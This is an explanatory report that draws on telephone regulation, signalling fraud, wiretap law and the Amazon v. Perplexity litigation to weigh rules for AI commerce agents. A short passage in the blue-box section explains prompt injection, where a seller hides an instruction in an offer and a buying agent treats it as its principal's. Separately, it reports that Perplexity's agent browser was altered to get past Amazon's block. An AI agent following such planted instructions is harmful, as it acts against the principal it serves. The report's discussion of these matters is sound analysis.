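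The FCC kept the 12-month and six-month notice periods but let a company give shorter notice of changes it could make within six months, provided it first sent a copy of the notice to every directly connected carrier. A carrier that couldn't adapt in time could object, but it had to explain why, describe what it was doing to catch up, and have a senior officer swear to the facts. A successful objection could delay the change until no later than six months after the original notice.

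Incumbents opposed much of this. Several told the FCC in 1996 that long notice would delay new services and reveal their plans, and Ameritech, one of the Bell companies, warned that competitors exchanging so much information could be accused of collusion. MFS, a competing carrier, wanted 18 months' notice of major changes. The FCC chose the Computer III timetable, finding that MFS had not shown a need for 18 months and that overlong notice could slow innovation.

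The FCC also declined to leave the timing of disclosure to private contracts. Incumbents argued that both sides lose when a connection fails, so both have reason to share information. The FCC answered that an incumbent connected most customers in its area without using anyone else's equipment, so announcing a change late would hurt the incumbent a little and its competitor a great deal.

Only the incumbent had to give notice of changes to its network. New carriers depended too heavily on that network to change their own in ways that harmed it, and the incumbent might have used their notices to learn their business plans. A comparable rule for AI agents would apply to a company that controlled a widely used protocol or a private extension of one, but not to an ordinary chair supplier.

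These rules required notice of changes but didn't make incumbents publish a complete specification. A competitor had to ask how the existing network worked under the separate duty to connect. A2A's specification is already public, so a disclosure law would add more where a company uses private extensions, or where a new version breaks software written for the old one. Twelve months would be a very long wait for a software update, and a lawmaker might do better to require the owner to keep supporting the old version for a time.

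### Telling partners first

An incumbent could also help its own businesses by telling them about a change before anyone else. The FCC banned this in 1996. An incumbent could not discuss a planned change with its affiliates, its competitors or any other outside company until it had given public notice. The FCC's *Notice of network changes* (2017) shows that the ban was still in paragraph (c) of 51.325 in October 2017.

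The FCC voted to repeal the ban that November. It had originally worried that incumbents would favor their own long-distance and equipment businesses, but by 2017 they had lost their near-monopoly and made little equipment. In the Federal Register (2017), the agency added that the ban had kept incumbents from answering customers' questions about the retirement of copper lines and from arranging with landlords to install fiber before the copper went out of use. ADT, the alarm company, feared that incumbents would gain an advantage in alarm monitoring, but the FCC replied that the alarm business had plenty of competition. An incumbent can now brief an affiliate early, though it must still publish once it reaches the make/buy point.

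The 1996 reasoning may apply better to agent protocols than it did to telephone companies in 2017. A company that controlled a popular protocol and also sold shopping agents could have its own agents ready for a new payment message on the day it appeared, while everyone else's agents failed at the checkout. The main danger would be addressed by a rule that the company's own product teams may not learn of a change before outside developers do. Computer II had a similar requirement. A ban on all early disclosure would be too blunt, because the protocol's developers need to test a change with outsiders before they settle it.

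### The end of the filings

Incumbents also had to file their notices with the FCC or certify that they had published them elsewhere. In March 2025 the agency's staff suspended this requirement for two years, and in July the commissioners proposed to abolish it. The FCC reported that it had processed more than 400 filings in two years without receiving any opposing comments. It also asked whether to stop enforcing the duty to give notice altogether, since incumbents' share of wireline voice connections had fallen to 25%.

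The commissioners ended the filings on March 26, 2026, but kept the duty to notify the public. According to the agency's summary of the order in the Federal Register (2026), incumbents must post their notices in an industry forum, in a trade publication or on their own websites, without a paywall. They must also directly notify connected carriers and 911 service providers when they retire copper lines or make changes at short notice. The order also ended the formal objection process, so carriers with complaints have to use less formal channels.

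The FCC refused to drop the public notice requirement because an unannounced change could cut off a competitor's customers, and because many 911 centers still receive calls through older equipment. When the order appeared in April, the amendments to the two main filing rules had no effective date, but companies were already excused from the paperwork under the 2025 suspension.

On behalf of competing carriers, INCOMPAS had asked the FCC to forbid incumbents from retiring copper lines where competitors relied on them and had no workable substitute. The FCC answered that section 251(c)(5) only lets it require notice. A disclosure duty gives competitors time to adapt to a harmful change but no way to stop it.

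The Computer III disclosure timetable still applies to the Bell companies' payphones. In *Information Collection Being Reviewed by the Federal Communications Commission under Delegated Authority* (2026), the FCC estimates that three companies together spend only 60 hours a year on these disclosures, though this figure leaves out whatever a company loses by delaying a launch.

The 400 uncontested filings could mean that nobody needed the notices, as the FCC concluded, or that the notices gave competitors enough warning that they had little reason to object. In 2017 the FCC had also kept the objection process because the possibility of an objection encouraged incumbents to cooperate. The notices' effect on competition is also hard to separate from that of the connection duty they supported.

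### Blue boxes

These disputes were about competition and delay. Disclosure also raises a security worry, because criminals can learn how to send valid messages from the same documents that competitors use. The telephone network is a famous example.

Bell engineers described their signalling in the company's technical journal. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) explained how a steady tone marked a long-distance line as idle. *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching* (Breen and Dahlbom, 1960) gave the pair of tones for each digit. The system was in-band, meaning the tones traveled over the same circuit as the callers' voices.

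The exchange at the far end therefore could not tell a tone sent by another exchange from one played by a caller. Someone could dial a toll-free number, play the 2,600 hertz idle tone to make the distant exchange release the call, and then play the tones for any number in the world. The billing equipment at the caller's end still recorded a free call. People called the devices that made these tones blue boxes, after the color of an early one.

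Publication did contribute to the fraud. In *Exploding the Phone* (2013), a history of telephone hacking, Phil Lapsley describes how Ralph Barclay, a student at Washington State University, built a blue box after reading the 1960 article in a library. But Lapsley also describes how Joe Engressia, a blind boy with perfect pitch, discovered in the 1950s that he could cut off a call by whistling, without having read anything about the signalling system. Callers could hear the tones on the line, and anyone with a tape recorder and some patience could have measured them. Secrecy would have delayed the fraud and kept some less determined people out of it, but it could not have protected the system for decades.

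AT&T first tried to catch people who used blue boxes. Between 1964 and 1970 it secretly monitored about 33 million long-distance calls for signs of the devices and recorded more than a million of those calls, so the weakness in its signalling also led to a loss of privacy for its customers. AT&T began to fix the weakness permanently in 1976 by sending signalling over separate data links that callers could not reach. The change required new equipment across the country, and a few rural lines still used the old tones in the 2000s.

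AI agents have a similar weakness. An agent's model receives its principal's instructions and the other side's messages as one stream of text, so a dishonest seller can hide an instruction in an offer, and the buying agent may follow it as if it came from its principal. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier compared it to the blue box and pointed out that language models have nothing like AT&T's separate signalling links.

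Keeping A2A's specification secret would do very little about this, because the attacker only needs a way to send the agent text. Companies protect themselves better by limiting what an agent may do without approval, as the chair buyer did by having its purchasing manager approve large charges.

### Designs that stayed secret

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Most cryptographers still accept this. A user can replace a stolen key in minutes, while replacing a compromised design in millions of devices takes years.

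The designers of GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, kept its encryption methods secret. In 1999 Marc Briceno worked out both of the main voice ciphers from an ordinary phone, and other researchers broke the weaker one almost immediately. TETRA, a radio standard from the 1990s that police forces and utilities use, also relied on secret ciphers. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue showed that one of them reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits, leaving about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer can try in full quickly. Secrecy had hidden this weakness from customers for more than 20 years, with no assurance that it was also hidden from foreign intelligence agencies. The standards body later published the ciphers.

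Secrecy sometimes helps. Peter Swire, a law professor, argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that it works best when an attacker gets only one or two chances and cannot learn from failure, as with a hidden pit in front of a fort. It works badly against someone who can probe a system thousands of times and share the results. Agents are easy to probe, since a stranger can send a selling agent many small variations of the same request. Outsiders would also soon work out a hidden message format from the messages themselves. The supplier still has good reason to keep its keys, its $120 minimum price and its fraud-detection rules secret, and a law could require the format to be published without exposing any of these.

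### Signalling System No. 7

The separate signalling network that stopped blue boxes from working came to use Signalling System No. 7, or SS7, which the United Nations' telecommunications agency first specified in 1980. Carriers and manufacturers worldwide used the same open specifications. Ordinary callers could no longer send control signals, but SS7's designers assumed that every carrier on the network was honest.

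When a traveler's phone connects to a foreign network, that network informs the traveler's home carrier, which then directs calls and texts there. SS7 gives the home carrier no cryptographic proof of who sent the message or whether the phone is really abroad. This risk was tolerable when a fairly small group of national telephone companies used SS7. Hundreds of mobile operators later joined them, and some rented access to other firms.

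In December 2014 two German researchers, Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl, showed separately that someone with access to the SS7 signalling network could locate phones and intercept calls and texts. In 2017 the operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that thieves who had already stolen bank customers' passwords had used SS7 to redirect texts containing security codes from German banks, and had then emptied the customers' accounts. Surveillance companies have also used SS7 access to track people's locations.

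Regulators moved slowly. In 2017 the FCC urged American carriers to adopt voluntary safeguards, mainly filtering out suspicious messages, and in 2024 it was still asking them what they had done. In April 2025 Britain's regulator, Ofcom, went further and banned British operators from leasing out Global Titles, the network addresses that let a company send and receive signalling messages. It gave operators time to end existing leases.

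The public SS7 specification made it easier for attackers to learn what a valid message looks like. But they still needed access to the network, and once they had it, their false messages worked because SS7 did not verify them. Authentication would have stopped much of the abuse even with the specification public. Every member needed the specification to connect, so hundreds of companies would have had to keep it secret.

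The case also complicates the argument for openness, because experts could read the SS7 specifications for more than 30 years and the flaw remained. A carrier that paid for better security would have gained little until the others did the same, which is a reason for a regulator to require it. Agents could have the same problem if a directory admitted companies once and its members then trusted anything sent by another member. A2A still makes signing Agent Cards optional.

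### STIR/SHAKEN and the signing of calls

Caller ID also relied on trust, since carriers generally passed on whatever number the caller's equipment supplied. Fraudsters displayed the numbers of banks, government offices or the victim's neighbors. In December 2019 Congress told the FCC to require a remedy, and the agency ordered large carriers to install STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for authenticating caller ID, on the internet-based parts of their networks by June 30, 2021. Many smaller carriers had until 2022 or 2023.

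STIR/SHAKEN is a published standard for signing a caller's number. The carrier where the call begins attaches a token that contains the calling number, the number called, the time and one of three grades:

- A means that the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number.
- B means that it knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number.
- C means only that it knows where the call entered its network.

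The carrier signs the token with a private key. The receiving carrier fetches the signer's certificate, checks that nobody has altered the token, and can use the result to label or block the call. Only carriers approved by the system's administrator can get certificates. The signature can't be forged without the key, even though anyone may read how the system works.

The caller-authentication system's coverage is much weaker than its cryptography, because a call loses its signature if any part of its route doesn't use Internet Protocol. By the FCC's count, about three-quarters of wireline voice connections used Internet Protocol in mid-2024, but a call may cross several networks. If every call crossed three networks, and each network had an independent 75% chance of preserving the signature, only 42% of calls would arrive signed. Real networks are more complicated, but TransNexus, which sells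 call-authentication software, found a similar share in its 2024 samples, with roughly 40% of calls arriving signed. To address the gap, the FCC proposed in 2025 that carriers with older equipment adopt some other form of caller authentication.

The effect on unwanted calls has been disappointing so far. YouMail, a company that makes a call-blocking app, estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 50.5 billion in 2021, 55 billion in 2023 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include pharmacy reminders and other calls that people want. More encouragingly, complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, but carriers also blocked more calls in those years, regulators brought more cases, and some people may have stopped complaining. STIR/SHAKEN may have made it harder to fake a phone number, but it has not greatly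 reduced automated calls, and a caller who uses a properly assigned number can get a valid signature.

A false claim to a number can also get an A. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a local Democratic Party figure who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, had given them an A without properly checking that its customer could use the number. It later paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case and agreed to stricter checks. The cryptography had worked as designed, but it could show only that Lingo had vouched for the number, which gave the FCC a company to hold responsible.

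A law that required agents to sign their offers would have the same limits. It would have to define what a signer must check about the principal behind an agent, and penalize signers who didn't check. It would also have to cover the routes that dishonest sellers and buyers would switch to. Most of the agent orders that Forter counted bypassed commerce protocols, so a signing rule that covered only those protocols would have missed them.

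## What did laws requiring tappable networks achieve, and what did they cost?

Police can also use signalling to learn whom a suspect calls and when. For most of the twentieth century, they could hear the call itself by attaching a wire to the suspect's line. New services made this harder in the 1980s and early 1990s. A tap on a home line missed calls that the suspect had forwarded elsewhere, and some mobile carriers' exchanges had too few ports for all the taps that judges had approved. In 1994 the FBI told Congress of 183 cases in which technology had hampered surveillance.

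Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) in October 1994. Federal law had required telephone companies to help with court-ordered wiretaps since 1970, but CALEA also required them to design their networks to make that help possible. Engineers call this built-in capability lawful intercept.

### The four capabilities

Section 103 of the act lists four things a carrier must be able to do when authorities have a court order or other lawful authorization:

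- Intercept all of one subscriber's communications as they happen, without picking up anyone else's.
- Provide call-identifying information, such as the numbers the subscriber dials, if it is reasonably available. Under an order that covers only this information, the carrier may not reveal where the subscriber is, beyond what the telephone number itself shows.
- Deliver both in a format that the authorities can send on to their own offices.
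- Do all this unobtrusively, protecting other people's privacy and the secrecy of the tap.

For security, Section 105 also requires a carrier to ensure that any interception within its switching premises can start only with lawful authorization and the active involvement of one of its own employees, so the police cannot switch on a tap by themselves. The FCC's rules require the carrier to keep a record of each tap, including the number tapped, the starting time, the officer who presented the order and the employee responsible.

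The act doesn't let law enforcement agencies dictate the design of a network or forbid a new service. Under section 107, a carrier complies if it follows a publicly available standard from an industry association or standards body. Anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the FCC to set a different one.

The industry published its standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997. The FBI asked for additions, while privacy groups objected that the standard already provided too much information, especially about the location of mobile phones. The FCC added six of the FBI's items in 1999. A federal appeals court struck down four of them in 2000 because the FCC had not justified them properly, and the FCC restored them with a fuller explanation in 2002. Settling what the law's four fairly short requirements meant for ordinary telephone calls had taken more than seven years.

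In Europe, national laws specify which companies must be able to intercept communications and who may order it, while the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes common technical standards for delivering the results. A manufacturer can therefore sell similar equipment in many countries, and an agency can receive intercepts from different carriers in one format. ETSI's design has three separate channels between the carrier and the authorities: one for the order and its administration, one for information about the communication, such as numbers and times, and one for its content. ETSI has a separate standard for handing over stored data.

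### Services outside CALEA

CALEA applies to telecommunications carriers but exempts information services, which the U.S. Congress defined to include electronic messaging. The law also doesn't require a carrier to decrypt a customer's communications unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them.

In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to companies that provide broadband over their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. The FCC relied on a clause in the law that covers services replacing a substantial portion of local telephone service. A federal appeals court upheld the decision 2–1 in 2006. Messaging apps remained outside the law.

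The law probably wouldn't cover the chair order from the first section either. A furniture supplier is not a carrier, and software that passes messages between two companies' computers closely resembles the electronic messaging that Congress exempted. The broadband companies that carry those messages must be able to copy them for the authorities. But A2A requires encryption for commercial use, and the broadband companies don't have the key, so the copy would be unreadable.

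### What the wiretaps produced

Judges authorized 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, down 24% from the year before, according to U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). Drug offenses were the most serious crime under investigation in 51% of applications. Wiretap investigations led to 5,633 arrests that year, and courts convicted 503 people in cases involving wiretaps. The convictions don't show how many of those arrests will end in conviction, because a case may take years to reach trial.

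These figures leave out foreign intelligence surveillance and are incomplete even for criminal cases. According to the U.S. Courts, judges in 2024 reported authorizing 558 wiretaps for which prosecutors submitted no matching data.

Wiretaps rose from 1,154 in the year Congress passed CALEA to 4,148 in 2015. *Government wiretaps* (Paganini, 2016) takes the 2015 figure from the official report. Wiretaps have since fallen by more than half. We can't tell from either trend how many taps would have failed without CALEA. In 94% of applications in 2025, investigators specified no location, usually because the target was a mobile phone. Police can't tap a mobile phone by attaching a wire to it, so they need the carrier's help, and it's reasonable to think that CALEA made that help faster and more reliable. But without the act, carriers would still have had to assist with court orders and would probably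 have built some of the same equipment.

Encryption has reduced the value of this capability. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2005* lists 13 state wiretaps that encountered encryption, and officials could still read the communications in all of them. In 2015, only seven state wiretaps encountered encryption, according to The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016). In 2025, officials encountered encryption in 525 state and federal wiretaps and could not decrypt 486, equivalent to 28% of all wiretaps authorized that year. In such cases, a carrier could deliver everything CALEA required without giving investigators anything they could read.

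### Who paid

Congress authorized $500 million to reimburse carriers for adapting equipment they had installed by January 1, 1995. The FBI spent much of the money on software licenses from the manufacturers of telephone exchanges, so that carriers could use the new functions without buying them. Carriers generally had to pay for compliance in newer equipment themselves. In 1999, the FCC collected manufacturers' estimates, which put the cost of the core standard at about $900 million. Some of this overlapped with the federal money, so the two sums can't simply be added.

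The cost of the broadband extension was harder to predict. American universities warned in 2005 that adapting their campus networks would cost at least $7 billion. The government then made clear that most private campus networks were exempt, so the universities never had to spend nearly that much. An estimate of compliance costs for agent protocols would be just as unreliable until lawmakers decided which companies the law covered.

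Using the capability also costs money. The average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963, including the work of monitoring it. If that average applied to all 1,735 authorizations, the year's wiretaps would have cost about $161 million.

### The wiretapping of the Greek government

Intercept functions can also be misused, and the federal payments and carriers' bills don't include the resulting harm. In the best-documented example, intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece for months in 2004 and 2005, beginning around the time of the Athens Olympics. The people they listened to included the prime minister, several senior ministers and the mayor of Athens.

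Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, two Greek computer scientists, reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007). Ericsson, which made Vodafone's exchanges, had included lawful intercept functions in a software upgrade. Vodafone had not bought the companion program for entering police orders and logging the taps. The intruders used the functions without a police order, and employees had no log to check for unauthorized taps.

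Vodafone discovered the problem in March 2005, after text messages failed to reach some customers. It removed the intruders' software before the authorities could trace who was receiving the calls, and investigators later found that other useful records were gone. Greece's communications privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in 2006. In 2015, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the US embassy in Athens.

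Capable intruders might have found a way to listen without Ericsson's intercept functions, but they would have had to build much more themselves. The case also suggests that a law in one country can create risks in another. Ericsson sold to carriers around the world, and the law required many of them to be able to intercept communications. Its customers could receive the intercept functions before they had the controls to use them safely.

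American equipment also had weaknesses. *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, describes evidence that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, gave to Canada's Parliament. Citizen Lab cited tests by the National Security Agency that found a security flaw in every CALEA-compliant switch tested. These results show that intercept functions are hard to build securely, though the tests may have allowed manufacturers to fix the flaws before the switches went into use.

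### Salt Typhoon

In the fall of 2024, reporters and then officials revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into American telecommunications companies. The group breached at least nine, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed in a joint statement that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and obtained private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies also confirmed that the intruders had copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from American law enforcement. The Record reported that the group had intercepted audio and text in some cases and had targeted officials from both 2024 presidential campaigns.

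A senior FBI official confirmed to reporters that the intruders reached systems that carriers use to comply with CALEA, but said those systems were not necessarily the way in, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024). At two of the companies, the evidence indicated that the intruders had been elsewhere in the network first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2025), a privacy group, however, asserts that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system CALEA required.

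The official statements do not establish whether the intruders listened to existing police taps, started new ones through the CALEA systems, or obtained a full list of surveillance targets. Even a partial list could be very damaging. The official noted that CALEA also covers court orders for surveillance of foreign powers' agents in the United States, so a Chinese intelligence officer who found a spy on the list could warn that spy to stop using the telephone.

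CALEA is therefore only partly to blame. Without it, carriers would still have kept call records for billing, and any carrier that carries out wiretap orders has to know whom it is tapping. But the act ensured that every major network had equipment for copying a chosen person's calls, which gave foreign spies a valuable target once they were inside the network.

### Did CALEA require carriers to secure their networks?

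In January 2025, days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 obliged carriers to protect their networks from unlawful access and interception. The agency reasoned that if interceptions could happen only with authorization, carriers had to prevent unauthorized ones. It thought carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring more than a password to log in, and fixing known flaws. It wanted these precautions throughout the company, since an intruder could enter through an office computer and move on to the wiretap system. The FCC also proposed rules that would require many communications companies to adopt plans for managing security risks.

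Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. EPIC opposed them, and in July staff from EPIC, Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute met with the FCC to defend the ruling (EPIC, 2025). The FCC rescinded both the ruling and the proposed rules on November 20, 2025. Chairman Carr and Commissioner Trusty voted in favor, and Commissioner Gomez voted against (FCC, 2025).

The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives the majority's legal reasons. Section 105 refers to interception within a carrier's "switching premises", but the January ruling covered the whole network. Courts have also read "interception" to mean capturing a communication as it travels, while measures such as stronger passwords protect stored data too. The majority also believed that the FCC could enforce CALEA only through rules adopted after public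 comment, and the FCC had not sought any.

The majority also thought the ruling was bad policy because it put the same vague duty on every carrier, whatever its size or risk, without identifying the most important weaknesses. The majority preferred voluntary cooperation. Carriers had told the agency that they were fixing flaws faster, tightening access to their systems and sharing more information about threats.

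Gomez (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, replied that the FCC was withdrawing its only meaningful response to Salt Typhoon without an enforceable replacement. She argued that Section 105 did impose a security duty, and that if the January ruling was unclear or hasty, the agency should have improved it through public comment. Her colleagues had declined her proposal to do so. She added that the other security requirements the majority listed had not prevented the intrusions.

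The majority has the better argument about the words of section 105, since "switching premises" is an odd way to describe a carrier's entire network, but Gomez is right to be more worried about the danger, because at the two companies the FBI described, the intruders reached the wiretap systems from other parts of the network, the route the January ruling was meant to close. As the FCC now reads CALEA, carriers must build an access point for the police but need not, under that law, secure the systems around it. A legislature that required companies to keep or disclose agents' records could avoid this gap by writing the security duty into the same law.

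### Should encrypted messages be tappable too?

Police officials argue that a judge's order should work on an encrypted message as it does on a telephone call. They complain that some providers lack the equipment to carry out an order, and that others can deliver the data but can't decrypt it, because only the sender and recipient hold the keys. A supporter of Canada's new surveillance bill said, in remarks on openparliament.ca, that investigations had gone cold solely because providers lacked the equipment. CALEA dealt with the equipment problem for telephone companies. Solving the decryption problem would require what cryptographers call exceptional access, a way for someone other than the sender and recipient to read the message when the authorities have an order.

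*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson and 14 other computer security experts, sets out the main technical objections to exceptional access. Modern messaging systems often delete keys soon after use so that a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages, but exceptional access would require someone to keep a way in. It would also complicate the software, creating more places for mistakes. Whoever held the access keys would be a target for intelligence agencies, and a company that opened messages for one government would find it hard to refuse another.

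Defenders of access reply that companies already guard very powerful secrets, such as the keys that authenticate software updates for millions of phones. But an access system would create more chances for error or abuse, because it would have to handle requests from many police forces every day, while a small team might use an update key a few times a month.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two officials at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested a different method in 2018, in which a messaging company could quietly add an investigator to a suspect's conversation without changing the encryption. Apple, Google, Microsoft, WhatsApp and dozens of other signatories objected that the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation. A criminal who gained control of the feature could also use it to hide in a chat.

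Opponents of exceptional access also say the police can instead search a suspect's device, ask the other person in the conversation for the messages, or use records of who contacted whom. These methods are often slower and more expensive, and they don't always work. The 486 wiretaps that officials couldn't decrypt in 2025 are a real loss, though the courts' figures don't show how many of those investigations failed as a result. The security evidence is stronger, because Greece and Salt Typhoon show that hostile intruders seek out intercept systems, and no one has yet demonstrated a large exceptional-access system that independent experts consider safe.

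### Canada's bill and AI services

Canada is considering a law that could extend intercept duties to AI services. Its government introduced Bill C-22 in March 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026). The Senate passed an amended version on December 3 by 58 votes to 6, according to Michael Geist's *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026). Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, is one of the bill's leading critics. The bill must now return to the House of Commons before it can become law.

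The bill covers any "electronic service provider" that serves people in Canada or does business there. An electronic service involves, among other things, creating, storing, processing or transmitting information in electronic form. *Surveillance By Design* (Geist, 2026) recounts that officials acknowledged this could include AI services. The public safety minister called the term "deliberately broad".

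The strictest duties would fall on "core providers", which the minister described as telecommunications, satellite and social media companies. According to Canada Regulatory Review's *Bill C-22 Strengthening Canada's Lawful Access Regime*, future regulations would require them to maintain the ability to intercept communications and to keep metadata (information about communications other than their content) for up to six months. The minister could also issue orders to any other electronic service provider, with the approval of an independent Intelligence Commissioner. Read literally, the definition of an electronic service provider would include a furniture supplier whose AI sales agent answers Canadian customers, though nobody in government has suggested such an order.

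The Government of Canada (2026) says this part of the bill gives police no new interception powers and only ensures that companies can comply with existing kinds of orders. Three academics, Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I*, call the attempt to address lawful access long overdue but contentious. A provider could refuse a requirement that would create a "systemic vulnerability", roughly a weakness that affects many users, not just the target. Canada's cybersecurity agency believes standardized arrangements would be safer than today's improvised ones.

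Citizen Lab wants Parliament to withdraw this part of the bill because it considers the safeguards vague and the government's power over providers almost unlimited. Geist notes that the bill borrows CALEA's decryption language but applies it to messaging services, which Congress excluded from CALEA. The Senate rejected an amendment that would have barred the government from forcing providers to weaken encryption. Signal has told Parliament it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

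Senators also declined to limit the retention duty to metadata that companies already collect. *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that public safety officials had told them the limit would undermine a key goal of the bill. A company might therefore have to start collecting information it has no business reason to hold.

### Interception and record-keeping

Interception and record-keeping serve different purposes. The chair buyer and its supplier could each save the messages their agents exchanged without letting anyone intercept them.

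| | Live interception | Records kept by the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the copy | A carrier or other intermediary | The buyer and the seller |
| When copying starts | After an order names a target | With the first message |
| Do the parties know? | No | Yes |
| Effect of encryption in transit | The copy may be unreadable | None, since each party has the readable text |
| Main weakness | It misses whatever happened before the order | A party may omit or alter something |

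A rule for agent commerce would have to rely on the parties' records. If the 200 chairs arrive three weeks late, the dispute begins after the agents have finished exchanging messages. A tap started then would capture nothing about the sale, and no judge would have had grounds to order one earlier. The two companies already hold the messages in readable form, so they can keep them without weakening any encryption. They can also save the purchasing manager's approval, which was never sent over A2A.

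Keeping records at the two companies also avoids creating a central store of everyone's dealings. In 2006 the EU began requiring telecommunications companies to retain data about nearly all their customers' communications, but its highest court annulled the law in 2014 as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. A company's own trading records are narrower, but they still need protection. Salt Typhoon stole stored call records as well as reaching wiretap systems, and a supplier's negotiating history would also be useful to a thief. Security, a time limit on storage and rules about who may read the records would matter as much as the duty to keep them.

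The case for live interception is stronger when both sides want to hide what they are doing. Two suppliers whose agents were fixing prices would not want to keep honest records, and neither would complain to a regulator. But this doesn't require a new intercept duty for agent protocols. American judges have been able to approve wiretaps in criminal price-fixing cases since 2006, and investigators can seek a warrant for logs held by the company that hosts an agent. Those logs might show the agents' messages in plain text, which a tap on the encrypted connection would not.

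## Must a platform let another company's agent in?

The chair supplier's agent answers other companies' agents because the supplier wants their orders, but some retailers refuse to deal with such agents. American law requires telephone companies to connect with each other but does not generally require websites to serve agents. The European Union has imposed narrower duties on a few very large platforms. Courts and regulators are now deciding how far existing law applies, mostly in disputes that began in 2025 or 2026.

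### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the web page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block them. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert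 AI agent access to marketplace*.

Amazon sued Perplexity that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

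On August 4, a three-judge panel threw out the order. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read that word as covering people and companies but not software, and they called the Assistant a tool. They also found that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason.

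According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's summary, the panel found Amazon's evidence of harm from cybersecurity risks unconvincing, and thought its claim that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product was weak and abstract.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court 11 days later. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. That accusation could matter a good deal, because the August ruling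 depended on how those servers behaved. No court had reached a final judgment when Amazon filed the amended complaint.

### Whose permission counts?

The district judge held that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. The appeals court did not rule on that question. It decided that Perplexity accessed nothing, so it did not need to consider who could have authorized the access.

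An older Ninth Circuit decision suggests that the user's permission isn't always enough. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and its users let it into their Facebook accounts. In 2016 the court held the company liable under the hacking law for continuing to access them after Facebook told it to stop. The judges in the Amazon case treated that decision as different because Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

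The result depends heavily on where the software runs. Suppose a shopper asks two agents to buy the same lamp from Amazon. One works through the browser on her laptop, and the other logs in to her account from an AI company's servers. She gives both the same permission, but the August ruling protects only the company behind the first agent. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by routing an agent's clicks through the customer's computer, though this does not in itself make the agent safer or more honest.

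Agents that use A2A usually connect one company's servers directly to another's. If the chair buyer runs its own agent, the buyer is plainly the one accessing the supplier's system, and it has an account there. If the buyer rents an agent hosted by an AI company, and the supplier has told that company not to access its system, the AI company could be in Power's position.

The August ruling also did not require Amazon to serve anyone. It removed one way to sue an agent's developer, but Amazon can still block agents by technical means and enforce its terms of service. Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. LinkedIn could not use the hacking law to stop hiQ, a data company, from collecting public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with hiQ agreeing to $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, as Ropes & Gray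 note.

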